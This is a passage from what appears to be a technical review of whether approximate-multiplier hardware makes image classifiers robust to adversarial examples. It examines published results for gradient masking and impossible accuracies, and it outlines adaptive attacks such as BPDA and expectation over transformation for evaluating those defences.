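Two studies from 2026 also found little protection in 8-bit arithmetic. *AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tested convolutional networks that decode brain signals, using recordings from nine people and three training runs for each. Under PGD, one of these networks, EEGNet, kept 22% to 24% accuracy in both 32-bit floating point and 8 bits, with or without retraining. Attacks transferred almost completely between the 32-bit network and the 8-bit version made without retraining, with a transfer efficiency of 0.994 in one direction and 0.997 in the other, where 1 would mean no loss. The result agrees with the bfloat16 test, although these networks were not image classifiers.

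In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) examined why 8-bit networks on small devices had looked more robust in earlier work. They compared the results of their own attack with figures from a 2024 study by Costa and Pinto. The table gives the accuracy of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 after each attack. Before the attacks, accuracy was between 84.8% and 88.3%.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | 32-bit network | 8-bit network |
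|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Class scores | 24.7% | 87.5% |
| Square attack, L∞ | Class scores | 6.1% | 82.3% |
| Boundary attack | Labels only | 7.7% | 6.5% |
| GeoDA | Labels only | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| PGD on a substitute | Labels only | 40.2% | 38.0% |

The boundary attack and GeoDA both succeeded against the 8-bit network, but a tester who used only ZOO would have thought it almost immune. ZOO estimates the gradient by changing a pixel very slightly and measuring how the scores change. In an 8-bit network, rounding can erase such a small change, so the estimated gradient is zero and the attack cannot start. The square attack tries random square patches instead of estimating a gradient, but it also relies on the scores.

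The two label-only attacks did need larger changes on the 8-bit network. Both needed an L∞ norm of 0.08, while on the 32-bit network the boundary attack needed 0.01 and GeoDA needed 0.03. These tests alone don't rule out that quantization gave some real protection.

Huckelberry and colleagues therefore held the size of the change fixed. They sent 50,000 images to the target, trained a substitute on the labels it returned, and ran PGD on the substitute with a budget of 8/255. The substitute agreed with the 8-bit network on only about five images in six, but the attack still lowered that network's accuracy by 47.3 points. It lowered the 32-bit network's accuracy by 44.6 points, although Huckelberry and colleagues describe it as specific to quantized hardware. The two networks differed more under the score-based attacks, which did badly on the 8-bit one.

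The Ax-FPM's steplike output could defeat score-based attacks for the same reason. PGD succeeded with an imperfect substitute, so its 0% success rate in Guesmi and colleagues' substitute test seems more likely to be due to a poor substitute than to the multiplier.

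## Attacks with full access to the approximate network

An attacker who knows about the approximate multiplier can attack the approximate network directly, computing gradients from its inexact arithmetic. Guesmi and colleagues tested this white-box attack in their 2021 and 2022 papers and concluded in both that the network remained robust. The 2021 results are consistent with a modest gain. The 2022 results look much better, but at least one is mathematically impossible.

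### Two attacks on a few digits

In 2021, Guesmi and colleagues needed five to six days of emulation to make each adversarial example, so they ran only DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, on what they call a limited number of MNIST digits. They don't give the number, but at that speed one computer would make fewer than 75 examples in a year.

The delay does not itself protect the network. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defence is no more robust because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. An attacker with an Ax-FPM chip could also run the network at full speed.

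These minimum-distance attacks should need larger changes to fool a more robust network. The average L2 norm of the changes was higher on the approximate LeNet-5 than on the exact network, by 5.12 for DeepFool and 1.23 for Carlini-Wagner. Guesmi and colleagues also report that the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of image quality, was 7.8 decibels lower for DeepFool and 4 decibels lower for Carlini-Wagner. A drop of d decibels means that the change is 10^(d/20) times as large, so the distances can be roughly estimated by combining this ratio with the difference in L2 norm.

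| Attack | Increase in L2 norm | Ratio implied by the decibels | Implied norm, exact network | Implied norm, approximate network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 5.12 | 2.45 | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.23 | 1.58 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

(They also report that the mean squared error rose sixfold for Carlini-Wagner and threefold for DeepFool. A drop of 7.8 decibels corresponds to a sixfold rise, so they probably swapped the two attacks.)

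A change of 8.6 is very large, since erasing an average MNIST digit takes a change of about 9. But Carlini-Wagner fooled the same network with changes less than half as large, so DeepFool's result is due more to the weakness of the attack than to the robustness of the network.

DeepFool divides the score by the size of the gradient to get its step length. If the approximate multiplier turns a slope into a staircase, the gradient on a flat part is too small and the step is too long. In the earlier example, a score of 1 and weights of (3, 4) gave a step of 0.2. If the measured gradient were a tenth as large, the step would be 2.

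A minimum-distance attack gives only an upper limit on the distance to the decision boundary, so the lower of two limits is closer to the true distance. On these digits, the approximate multiplier therefore increased the change needed to alter the network's prediction by at most about 60%.

### Accuracy within a fixed budget

By 2022, Guesmi and colleagues had a faster emulation and ran FGSM and PGD attacks on networks that used the approximate bfloat16 multiplier. On MNIST, with an L∞ budget of 0.5, LeNet-5 kept about 80% accuracy under FGSM and 85% under PGD. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.06, AlexNet kept 80% under FGSM and 90% under PGD. VGG-11 also kept 90% under PGD on ImageNet with a budget of 0.06. The first convolutional layer was exact in both AlexNet and VGG-11.

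They attacked only images that the exact network had classified correctly, and they don't say how many. For ImageNet the number must have been small. One run of VGG-11 took 7,200 seconds, and their PGD used 40 steps by default:

40 × 7,200 seconds = 288,000 seconds = 80 hours

That is more than three days per image for one budget, not counting the time needed to calculate gradients. On one computer, ten images would take a month and 100 images would take 11 months. If the 90% was nine images out of ten, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to almost 100%.

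The MNIST test had no such limit. A run of LeNet-5 took 9 seconds, so 40 steps took six minutes, and 40 steps on each of 1,000 digits would have taken about four days.

### An impossible result on MNIST

If an image's pixel values lie between 0 and 1, setting every pixel to 0.5 changes none of them by more than 0.5. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can therefore turn every MNIST digit into the same grey square. A deterministic network gives that square a single label, which is correct for at most one class of digit. The most common digit in the test set is 1, with 1,135 of the 10,000 images, so no network can have a robust accuracy above about 11% at this budget.

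Guesmi and colleagues report 85%, more than seven times the limit. PGD failed on more than four fifths of the images that the grey square would have made the network misclassify, even though the grey square requires no gradient, queries or knowledge of the network.

The argument assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1, as Guesmi and colleagues state. Many programs instead standardise MNIST images by subtracting the average pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation. If Guesmi and colleagues had measured the budget on that scale, 0.5 would correspond to a shift of only about 0.15 on the 0 to 1 scale and the result would be possible, but they give no sign of having done so.

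Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, used the same argument against an unrelated defence. Its designers had reported an accuracy of more than 60% on MNIST at a budget of 0.5, where Carlini puts the limit at 10%, the accuracy of guessing among ten classes. He concluded from the published figures alone that the evaluation must contain a mistake, and then found it in the code. Changing one line reduced the accuracy to 0%.

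An impossible accuracy proves that the attacks were inadequate, but it does not show the true accuracy at smaller budgets. A budget of 0.06 is too small to turn photographs grey, so the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results need a different check.

### Gradient masking and its signs

One check is to look for gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't lead to them. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that the design of a defence makes unavoidable, and they distinguish three causes:

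- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the network contains a step that has no usable derivative, or because of numerical problems.
- **Stochastic gradients** vary from run to run because the defence is random.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** become too small or too large to use, typically after a very long chain of computation.

The approximate multiplier could cause shattered gradients because its output changes in steps, and vanishing gradients because it inflates the network's scores. It can't cause stochastic gradients because it is deterministic.

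Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that the machine learning conference ICLR accepted in 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks to overcome this, and broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. They also list five signs that obfuscated gradients have affected an evaluation, and the results of Guesmi and colleagues show four of them.

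| Sign | Approximate networks |
|---|---|
| A single-step attack does more damage than an iterative one | Yes: FGSM fooled 20% of images on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and PGD only 15% and 10% |
| An attack with less access does more damage than a white-box attack | Yes, for PGD: images made on the exact network succeeded 28% and 31% of the time, and white-box images 15% and 10% |
| An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images | Yes, in effect: 85% of digits survived a budget of 0.5 |
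| Random changes fool the network where gradient attacks fail | Not tested |
| A larger budget does not bring more success | Yes, for the many images that kept the right label at every budget |

PGD should never do worse than FGSM at the same budget, because it can correct its direction after each small step. When it does worse, it has probably got stuck. PGD can stop on the first flat step of the staircase, while FGSM makes one large jump that may carry it across several.

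The comparison with transfer attacks is less well controlled. Guesmi and colleagues ran the transfer tests with the 32-bit Ax-FPM and did not state the budgets, which may have been larger than 0.06 on CIFAR-10. But on MNIST a budget of 0.5 is enough to make all the digits identical, so a difference in budget does little to explain the white-box attack's weaker result. An attacker who ignored the inexact arithmetic did almost twice as well with PGD as one who took it into account.

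Athalye and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Its designers reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack, but adversarial images made on another network reduced it to 67%. A stronger white-box attack later reduced accuracy much further.

Guesmi and colleagues did not try random changes to the images. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 per image, which would take ten days for a single digit at 9 seconds a run.

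More direct evidence comes from Guesmi and colleagues' own explanation of the results. They say some images survive every budget because the input gradient is "almost equal to zero", which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Their pictures of the gradient for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet show the same thing. They count this as a reason the defence works, but it is gradient masking, which they criticise in the related-work sections of both papers because it leaves networks vulnerable to attackers who don't use gradients. In 2021 they also warned that a defence that makes gradients vanish "undermines the model reliability".

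The paper describes its white-box attacker as someone who knows about the defence and can adapt to it, but its experiments used standard attacks that were not adapted to the approximate multiplier.

### How large scores erase the gradient

A small gradient should not stop FGSM or PGD, because both use only its sign. A pixel with a gradient of 0.000001 moves as far as one with a gradient of 1. The attack stalls only where the gradient is exactly zero, and it moves a pixel in the wrong direction where the sign is wrong. Inflated scores can make the gradient round to exactly zero.

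Suppose that only two classes are in contention and the margin is m. The probability of the true class is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p. Its gradient with respect to the image is

∇ loss = −(1 − p) · ∇m

The attacker can use the second factor, ∇m, to work out how to reduce the margin. The first factor only scales ∇m, but it shrinks very quickly as the margin grows.

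| Margin | 1 − p |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.00005 |
| 17 | 0.00000004, which rounds to 0 |

In 32-bit floating point, the numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart. Once the margin exceeds roughly 17, p is rounded to exactly 1, so 1 − p is 0 and the gradient vanishes. The exact threshold depends on the software, because some programs handle each class separately and keep a tiny remainder from the wrong class. In bfloat16, which has far fewer digits, this would happen at a margin of about 6.

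The Ax-FPM's design makes large margins likely. AlexNet has four approximate convolutional layers when its first layer is exact. If each enlarged its sums by 30% and the constants made little difference, the margin would grow by a factor of 2.9, for example from 6 on the exact network to 17. This scaling would not hinder the attacker in ideal arithmetic, but on a computer it could stop PGD at the first step.

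This fits another observation by Guesmi and colleagues in 2022. They divided the attacked images into strong cases, which resisted large budgets, and weak cases, which failed at small ones, and found that the network was much more confident about the strong cases. Real robustness could also produce this pattern, since an image with a large margin may lie further from the boundary. But attacks would still cross a distant boundary as the budget grew, and the strong cases on MNIST held at every budget.

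The Carlini-Wagner attack avoids this problem because it uses the difference between logits, whose gradient does not shrink as the margin grows. That may be why it could fool the approximate LeNet-5 with moderate changes, while PGD failed on most digits even with a budget of 0.5. The multiplier's staircase can still misdirect the attack because it affects the gradient of the logits themselves.

### Comparison with adversarially trained networks

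The ImageNet result is also implausible compared with those of networks trained to resist attack. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public ranking of such networks, each tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

For a fair comparison, the approximate networks' accuracies must be converted to a share of all images. The exact VGG-11 classified 76.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so an accuracy of 90% on those photographs is 69% of the total. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, where the exact network classified 81% correctly, the same accuracy is 73% of the total. A perturbation budget of 0.06 is about 15/255.

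| Network | Images | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, approximate bfloat16 | ImageNet | 15/255 | 73% | 69% |
| Best on RobustBench (Swin-L) | ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.6% | 59.7% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | ImageNet | 4/255 | 76.5% | 0% |
| AlexNet, approximate bfloat16 | CIFAR-10 | 15/255 | 79% | 73% |
| Best on RobustBench (WideResNet-94-16) | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
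| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 94.8% | 0% |

Taken at face value, the results would put an old network with ordinary training nine points above the best robust ImageNet network in robust accuracy, even against an attacker with almost four times the budget. At equal budgets the gap would be wider, because a network's true robust accuracy can only fall as the budget grows.

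The best ImageNet networks reached a similar level in other measurements. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 30 of them and found robust accuracies from about 26% to 64%, with an average of 47%. This robustness came with lower clean accuracy, on average 8.5 points below what the same architectures reach with ordinary training. The approximate VGG-11 lost 3.3 points of clean accuracy.

The choice of attack does not explain the difference either. PGD is only a little weaker than AutoAttack on networks with usable gradients. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for four adversarially trained ImageNet networks on the same 1,000 photographs. Swin-L kept 63.9% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD and 62.3% under AutoAttack. The largest gap, for ResNet-101, was 4.3 percentage points.

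The approximate networks are not eligible for the RobustBench ranking, which accepts only networks whose gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero. Croce and colleagues set this rule because defences that break it often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

### What the L2 results could still show

The Carlini-Wagner result from 2021 is better evidence of a real gain than any of the FGSM and PGD figures. The attack succeeded and its loss does not fade at high confidence, yet its changes were still about 1.6 times as large. The approximate multiplier may have moved the decision boundary further from those digits, or the staircase may have caused the attack to make larger changes than necessary.

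A test that needs little computation could help separate the two. For each digit, the change that fools the exact network, which has an average size of about 2.1, could be lengthened in the same direction until the approximate network also gives a wrong label. Ten runs, each halving the interval, would closely locate the point where the label becomes wrong. If that point usually came well before 3.3, the white-box attack's estimate of the distance was too high. A later point would prove little, because a smaller change in another direction might also fool the network.

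Future tests might also show none of the five warning signs. For example, PGD might beat FGSM, and accuracy might fall steadily to zero as the budget grew. That would be an improvement, but it would not prove robustness. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents parametric noise injection as a counterexample. This defence adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the signs.

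One version of the defence raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 51% to 61% under ordinary PGD, on 100 ImageNet classes with a perturbation budget of 4/255. When Popovic and colleagues averaged each gradient over 25 noisy runs, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the defence.

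## Adaptive attacks that replace the missing gradient

At the end of their 2022 paper, Guesmi and colleagues concede that an attacker could probably adapt to their defence by defining a surrogate function for the network's gradient. They expect the hard part to be working out how the approximation affects that gradient.

A general method for attacks that replace the missing gradient has existed since 2018, and it doesn't need a detailed model of the multiplier's errors. Nobody appears to have published such an attack on an Ax-FPM network, so the evidence comes from how the method works and from the results of adaptive attacks on similar defences.

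### Inexact products, exact derivatives

Athalye and colleagues designed BPDA for networks in which some layer has a missing or useless derivative. The attacker needs a smooth function whose output is close to that layer's output, and uses it only to compute derivatives.

For an approximate multiplier, the natural smooth function is exact multiplication. The exact product a × b changes at rate b when a changes, and at rate a when b changes. In a trained network, one of the two numbers is a fixed weight and the other is a pixel or a value computed from pixels, so the derivative the attacker needs is simply the weight. If ⊗ stands for approximate multiplication, a layer computes

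s = w₁ ⊗ x₁ + w₂ ⊗ x₂ + …

and the attacker assumes that s changes at rate w₁ when x₁ changes. The attack then has five steps:

1. Run the image through the approximate network and keep the values from every layer.
2. Calculate the loss from the approximate network's output.
3. Work backwards to the pixels, using the weights as the derivatives of the products.
4. Move the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss, staying within the budget.
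5. Repeat until the approximate network gives a wrong label or the attack stops making progress.

A classifier with a single input pixel x shows why this helps. Suppose its exact margin is 2 − 4x, but the approximate arithmetic first rounds x down to a multiple of 0.2, so the approximate margin is a step function. An ordinary gradient attack that starts at x = 0.30 computes a slope of zero and never moves. BPDA uses the exact slope of −4, so it raises x, which should lower the margin. The table shows the BPDA attack in steps of 0.05.

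| Pixel x | Exact margin | Approximate margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.35 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.55 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.60 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Several steps change nothing, but the attack continues and succeeds at 0.60. A minimum-distance attack on the exact network would have stopped just past 0.50, where the approximate network still gives the right label.

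In a real network, the exact derivative will sometimes point the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA therefore often needs more steps than an ordinary attack, but that slightly wrong gradients still lead to an adversarial example over many steps.

They also found that the substitute must be used only in the backward pass. When they used it in both passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and became many times weaker against thermometer encoding, which BPDA had reduced to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With an approximate multiplier, using exact products in both passes means attacking the exact network, as in the transfer tests. In BPDA, the approximate network's forward pass determines which ReLU units are active, how large the loss is and when the attack has succeeded. Poor transfer from the exact network is therefore little evidence that BPDA would fail.

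The Ax-FPM's large average error should not matter much either. If every product in a layer is a third too large, the layer's output changes a third faster than the exact derivative predicts, but the gradient points in the same direction. Only the irregular part of the error can mislead the attacker, and some of that averages out over the many products in a sum. An attacker can test the substitute gradient by moving an image a short distance along it, then the same distance in random directions, and comparing how far the approximate network's margin falls. If exact derivatives work poorly, the attacker could instead use the multiplier's average slope, measured over a range of inputs.

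### A loss that survives large scores

BPDA replaces the missing gradient of the staircase function, but it does not correct the Ax-FPM's inflated scores, which can make the gradient of the usual loss round to zero. Multiplying that zero by exact weights still gives zero, so the attacker also needs a loss computed on the logits, such as the one in the Carlini-Wagner attack.

This change of loss may matter more than BPDA. Guesmi and colleagues don't explain how they calculated gradients through the approximate multiplier in their white-box tests. They mention emulating the backward pass, so they may have applied the ordinary derivative rules for products and done the arithmetic inexactly. If so, they were already using a rough form of BPDA, and the staircase could not have made the gradients vanish. Inflated scores would then be the more likely cause.

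A similar defence failed for this kind of reason. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences and broke all of them. One combined several networks through an error-correcting code, and its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues took that as a clear sign of gradient masking. They found that the defence passed its outputs through a numerically unstable chain of exponentials and logarithms. They removed the unstable steps and used a loss on the raw scores, which cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 20%.

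Three refinements then took accuracy below 5%: targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, running each attack from five random starting points, and counting an image as fooled if any step of the attack had fooled it. Guesmi and colleagues instead ran PGD through all its steps. On a staircase function, a later step can undo an earlier success, so a tester who checks only the final image may miss it.

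### Other ways round the gradient

Attackers have several alternatives to BPDA, and each needs different access.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence images made on the exact network | The weights | May need larger changes |
| BPDA with a loss on logits | The weights and the multiplier's behaviour | Many steps, each through the approximate network |
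| Queries that use class scores | The target's scores | Coarse arithmetic can hide small changes in the scores |
| Queries that use labels | The target's labels | Often thousands of queries per image |
| A substitute trained on the target's outputs | Labels or scores for many images | The substitute is an imperfect copy |

The adaptive attack that needs the least computation is to make high-confidence adversarial images on the exact network, because the attacker doesn't have to emulate the approximate multiplier until the final check. This attack defeated other fixed approximate multipliers in Samavatian and colleagues' tests, but nobody seems to have reported it for the Ax-FPM with a stated budget.

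An attacker could also combine these routes, starting with high-confidence images from the exact network, using BPDA on those that fail, and sending label-only queries for the rest. Someone with the weights and the device could also fine-tune the exact copy on the device's answers. That substitute would start much closer to the target than one trained without the weights.

### What emulators already do

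Some researchers may have used something close to BPDA without calling it that. *AdaPT* (Danopoulos, Zervakis and colleagues, 2022) describes an emulator that runs and retrains approximate networks. The emulator looks up each approximate product in a table, which has no derivative, so retraining requires a substitute for the gradient. The simplest choice is to treat the product as exact, though it is not certain that AdaPT does this.

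Askarizadeh and colleagues ran FGSM, BIM and PGD inside AdaPT but don't say how they computed the gradients. Their results suggest that the gradients worked, because on LeNet-5 no approximate network did better than the exact one at L∞ budgets of 0.15 or more. If the gradients had been zero, FGSM would have left the images unchanged, and the approximate networks would have kept their clean accuracy while the exact network's accuracy collapsed. If the attacks used exact derivatives, they were close to BPDA tests, which would help explain why the gains were so small.

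Elias used a related emulator, TransAxx, which also looks up products in a table and supplies its own backward pass. He used it to make BIM images on an 8-bit ResNet-32 with exact multipliers. As with PGD, these images cut the accuracy of a network with the same weights to 0%, or to about 2% after adversarial training. Neither the table nor the rounding to 8 bits has a useful derivative, so the emulator must have supplied a good substitute. Elias could have used the same tool to attack his approximate networks directly, but he tested those only with images from another network.

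These results also contradict Della Torca's argument that gradient attacks cannot threaten approximate networks because their loss has no usable derivative. He trained his networks with quantization in place, which requires a substitute gradient for the rounding step, and an attacker can use the same substitute.

### The defeat of EMPIR

The nearest precedent for a broken low-precision defence is EMPIR, another of the thirteen defences in Tramèr and colleagues' study. Its CIFAR-10 version predicts the label by majority vote among three networks: one with full precision, one with 4-bit weights and 2-bit activations, and one with 2-bit weights and activations. The idea is that an image that fools one network may not fool the others.

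EMPIR had already used a substitute gradient much like BPDA's in its own evaluation, and reported an accuracy of 13.5% under 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the class probabilities of EMPIR's three networks and ran 100 steps of PGD on the average. This cut accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031, less than a third of the budget in the first attack. A smaller budget should leave accuracy higher, so the first attack must have missed many adversarial examples.

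Their loss was not ideal, because fooling a majority vote takes only two of the three networks, while the average also rewards the attacker for fooling the third. They planned to improve the loss if necessary but did not need to. EMPIR therefore shows that low precision can give almost no protection and that a substitute gradient does not by itself make an evaluation strong.

k-Winners-Take-All, another of the thirteen defences, disrupts attacks in a way more like the Ax-FPM. It replaces ReLU with a function that keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the network's output jumps and its gradient becomes useless. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented this defence too. They advise using query attacks when a loss is hard to differentiate, even if the attacker has full access to the network.

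Neither defence uses approximate multipliers, and EMPIR's low-precision networks have their own trained weights. The precedents make the Ax-FPM's white-box results hard to trust, but they don't show how far its accuracy would fall.

### Query attacks on approximate networks

Casola and Della Torca (2024), in *Transfer Adversarial Attacks through Approximate Computing*, reversed the usual transfer test by making adversarial images on approximate networks and trying them on other networks. Della Torca gives the details in his thesis. The attack targeted two approximate versions each of MinNet, ResNet8 and ResNet24, using CIFAR-10 photographs that the networks had classified correctly. It was a version of the one-pixel attack that adds another pixel whenever it fails, up to a limit of 50.

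| Attacked approximate network | Images | Fooled |
|---|---|---|
| MinNet, two versions | 2,254 and 2,361 | 98% and 98% |
| ResNet8, two versions | 2,458 and 2,577 | 94% and 93% |
| ResNet24, two versions | 2,399 and 2,646 | 94% and 90% |

These rates weaken the evidence from his other one-pixel experiment, in which the attack fooled approximate versions of ResNet8 and ResNet24 on fewer than a third of images. The attack probably failed on most of the other images because of the limits on it. He gives no matching figures for exact networks, so the approximate ones may still be somewhat harder to fool. Fifty pixels is also about 5% of a CIFAR-10 image.

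Between 55% and 79% of the images also fooled the exact 8-bit version of the same network. The rest did not, even though the exact network has no special defence, as one would expect if approximation had only moved the decision boundary.

The images transferred about as well between the two approximate versions of each network, with success rates of 51% to 72%. A manufacturer who kept the choice of multipliers secret, or varied it between products, would therefore gain limited protection, because an attacker could buy a similar device, make the images on it and expect more than half to fool the target. The images transferred less reliably between architectures. Those made on MinNet fooled the ResNet24 versions 12% to 17% of the time, while those made on ResNet24 fooled the MinNet versions 37% to 43% of the time.

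### Substitutes for real devices

Huckelberry and colleagues avoided the missing gradient by attacking 8-bit networks through a substitute model. They built the substitute by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so the attacker doesn't need to know the target's weights or architecture. Even single-step FGSM on the substitute cut the target's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 50%, and PGD cut it to 38%.

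They also estimated how long the queries would take on three commercial microcontroller boards, with a second microcontroller replacing the camera and reading the predicted label from an output pin. Collecting the 50,000 labels would take half an hour to 3.4 hours. The substitute can then produce any number of adversarial images without further queries. The square attack queries the device for every image and would take 9 to 68 hours for the same 1,000 test images.

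The method did much worse on a second task, deciding whether a photograph contains a person. PGD lowered the 8-bit network's accuracy only from 86% to 76% and had about the same effect on the 32-bit version. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that two-class problems are harder to attack because there is only one boundary to cross. The substitute was also less accurate than the target, at about 70% to 72%, so a poor copy may be part of the reason.

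An outsider could use the same method against the Ax-FPM. An attacker with a real Ax-FPM chip could collect 50,000 labels quickly, but researchers who have only the 2022 emulation would need more than five days to collect that many for LeNet-5 and more than eight months for AlexNet.

### A decisive test

The main requirement is an attack designed for the approximate network, with a stated budget and enough images. LeNet-5 on MNIST and AlexNet on CIFAR-10, both using the approximate bfloat16 multiplier, are good targets because they have the most striking white-box results. Each needs to be compared with an exact bfloat16 network that has the same weights.

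The tester would first run PGD on the exact network, using the loss on logits and the full budget, and try the resulting images on the approximate network. The tester would then run BPDA, starting both from the images that failed to fool the approximate network and from several random points. If BPDA also failed on an image, the tester would use HopSkipJump to attack the approximate network directly. An image would count as correctly classified only if every attack on it failed. Running FGSM, BIM and PGD with ordinary gradients would add little, because they are so similar that whatever stops one usually stops the others.

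The number and size of the steps also need tuning. Tramèr and colleagues show how much this can matter by attacking a defence that trained several networks to disagree with each other. Its designers reported 48% accuracy at a budget of 0.01. Tripling the step size cut this to 26%, and raising the number of steps to 250 cut it to 10%. With three repeats, it fell to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original, reduced it to 0%. Against a staircase, the tester should also try steps large enough to cross its flat parts.

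These budgets would cover both large and modest gains:

| Images | L∞ budgets | Check on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | At 0.5, accuracy must be no higher than about 11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 | At 0.5, accuracy must be no higher than about 10% |

The smaller budgets matter because an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has almost no accuracy left at 8/255, so a slight improvement would not show there. The tester should also run a minimum-distance test in L2, recording the smallest change that any attack finds for each image. This test matters because the best evidence for the Ax-FPM is that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed changes about 60% larger.

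Another useful control is an exact network with all its logits multiplied by four, which is as robust as the original. If the attack does worse on it, large logits are interfering with the attack, and the results for the approximate network are unreliable.

A thousand images would be enough to test the published claims. At an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. If the network misclassified every attacked image, its true accuracy under attack would almost certainly be below 0.3%. Testing a claimed gain of one or two points would take several thousand images.

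### The cost of emulation

Running BPDA on 1,000 images with 100 steps and five starting points takes up to 500,000 runs of the approximate network for each budget. The backward pass uses exact multiplication and adds comparatively little time. The table compares the run times that Guesmi and colleagues reported in 2022 with a rate calculated from Elias's search, which took about 14 hours to test 1,500 configurations on 10,000 attacked images each.

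| Network and emulation | Time per image | 500,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, Guesmi and colleagues | 9 seconds | 52 days |
| AlexNet, Guesmi and colleagues | 450 seconds | 7 years |
| VGG-11, Guesmi and colleagues | 7,200 seconds | 114 years |
| ResNet-32, Elias | About 0.003 seconds | 28 minutes |

Elias used a laptop with a graphics processor, so the difference comes mainly from the software. His emulator looks up products in a table of 256 × 256 entries. A table of 128 × 128 mantissa products would completely reproduce the approximate bfloat16 multiplier, because only its mantissa product is inexact and the seven stored bits of a mantissa give 128 possible values. Handling the exponents would take extra time, but even at a tenth of Elias's speed, the 500,000 runs would take less than five hours.

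A table for the 32-bit Ax-FPM would be far too large, but there is another shortcut. AMA5 only copies its inputs, so if every adder in the array is an AMA5, each digit of the mantissa product copies the output of one AND gate. A program can work out once which gate feeds which digit and then skip all 23 rows of adders.

An adaptive attack can start from public code. The PyTorch code that Guesmi, Alouani and colleagues released as *Implementation of our proposed defense strategy against adversarial attacks "Defensive Approximation (DA)"* includes the Ax-FPM and both kinds of approximate layer. Faster tools are also available. Danopoulos and colleagues report that AdaPT runs up to 53.9 times as fast as a basic emulation, and *FAME* (2026) presents a platform for evaluating approximate multipliers on programmable chips.

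Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, while its designer has to show that no attack can succeed. If BPDA or HopSkipJump reduced the approximate network's accuracy to that of the exact network at every budget, the white-box claim would be refuted. If the approximate network remained more accurate at the small budgets, and the gap did not shrink with more steps or a different kind of attack, that would be the first good evidence that the Ax-FPM makes a network harder to fool.

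## Errors that vary from run to run, in simulation and on chips

The Ax-FPM makes the same error every time it multiplies the same two numbers, so an attacker works on a fixed function. A network with random errors gives a different output and gradient each time it processes the same image. The gradient from a single run mixes the network's general tendency with the noise of that run.

Athalye and colleagues deal with this by averaging, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker tries to raise the average loss over all the random errors that could occur. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker runs the network k times on the same image and calculates

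∇ₓ E[loss] = E[∇ₓ loss] ≈ (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) / k

where E is the average over the random errors and g₁ to gₖ are the gradients from the separate runs. If the noise in one gradient has standard deviation σ and the runs are independent, the noise in the average has standard deviation

σ / √k

Averaging over four times as many runs therefore halves the noise. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the noise matters when it flips that sign. Suppose the true average gradient at one pixel is 0.1 and the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3.

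| Runs averaged | Noise in the average | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.095 | 15% |
| 25 | 0.06 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.04% |

Taking many small steps has a similar effect. If the sign is wrong in 37% of steps, 100 steps still move the pixel, on average, as far in the right direction as 26 correct steps would.

Athalye and colleagues used averaging to attack stochastic activation pruning, which randomly sets some of the values inside the network to zero. Its designers had tested it only with a single-step attack. An iterative attack that added up ten gradients at each step cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at an L∞ budget of 0.031. Averaging also cut the accuracy of another defence to 0%. This defence resized and padded each image at random, and its designers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack over more of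 the random choices as "computationally impossible".

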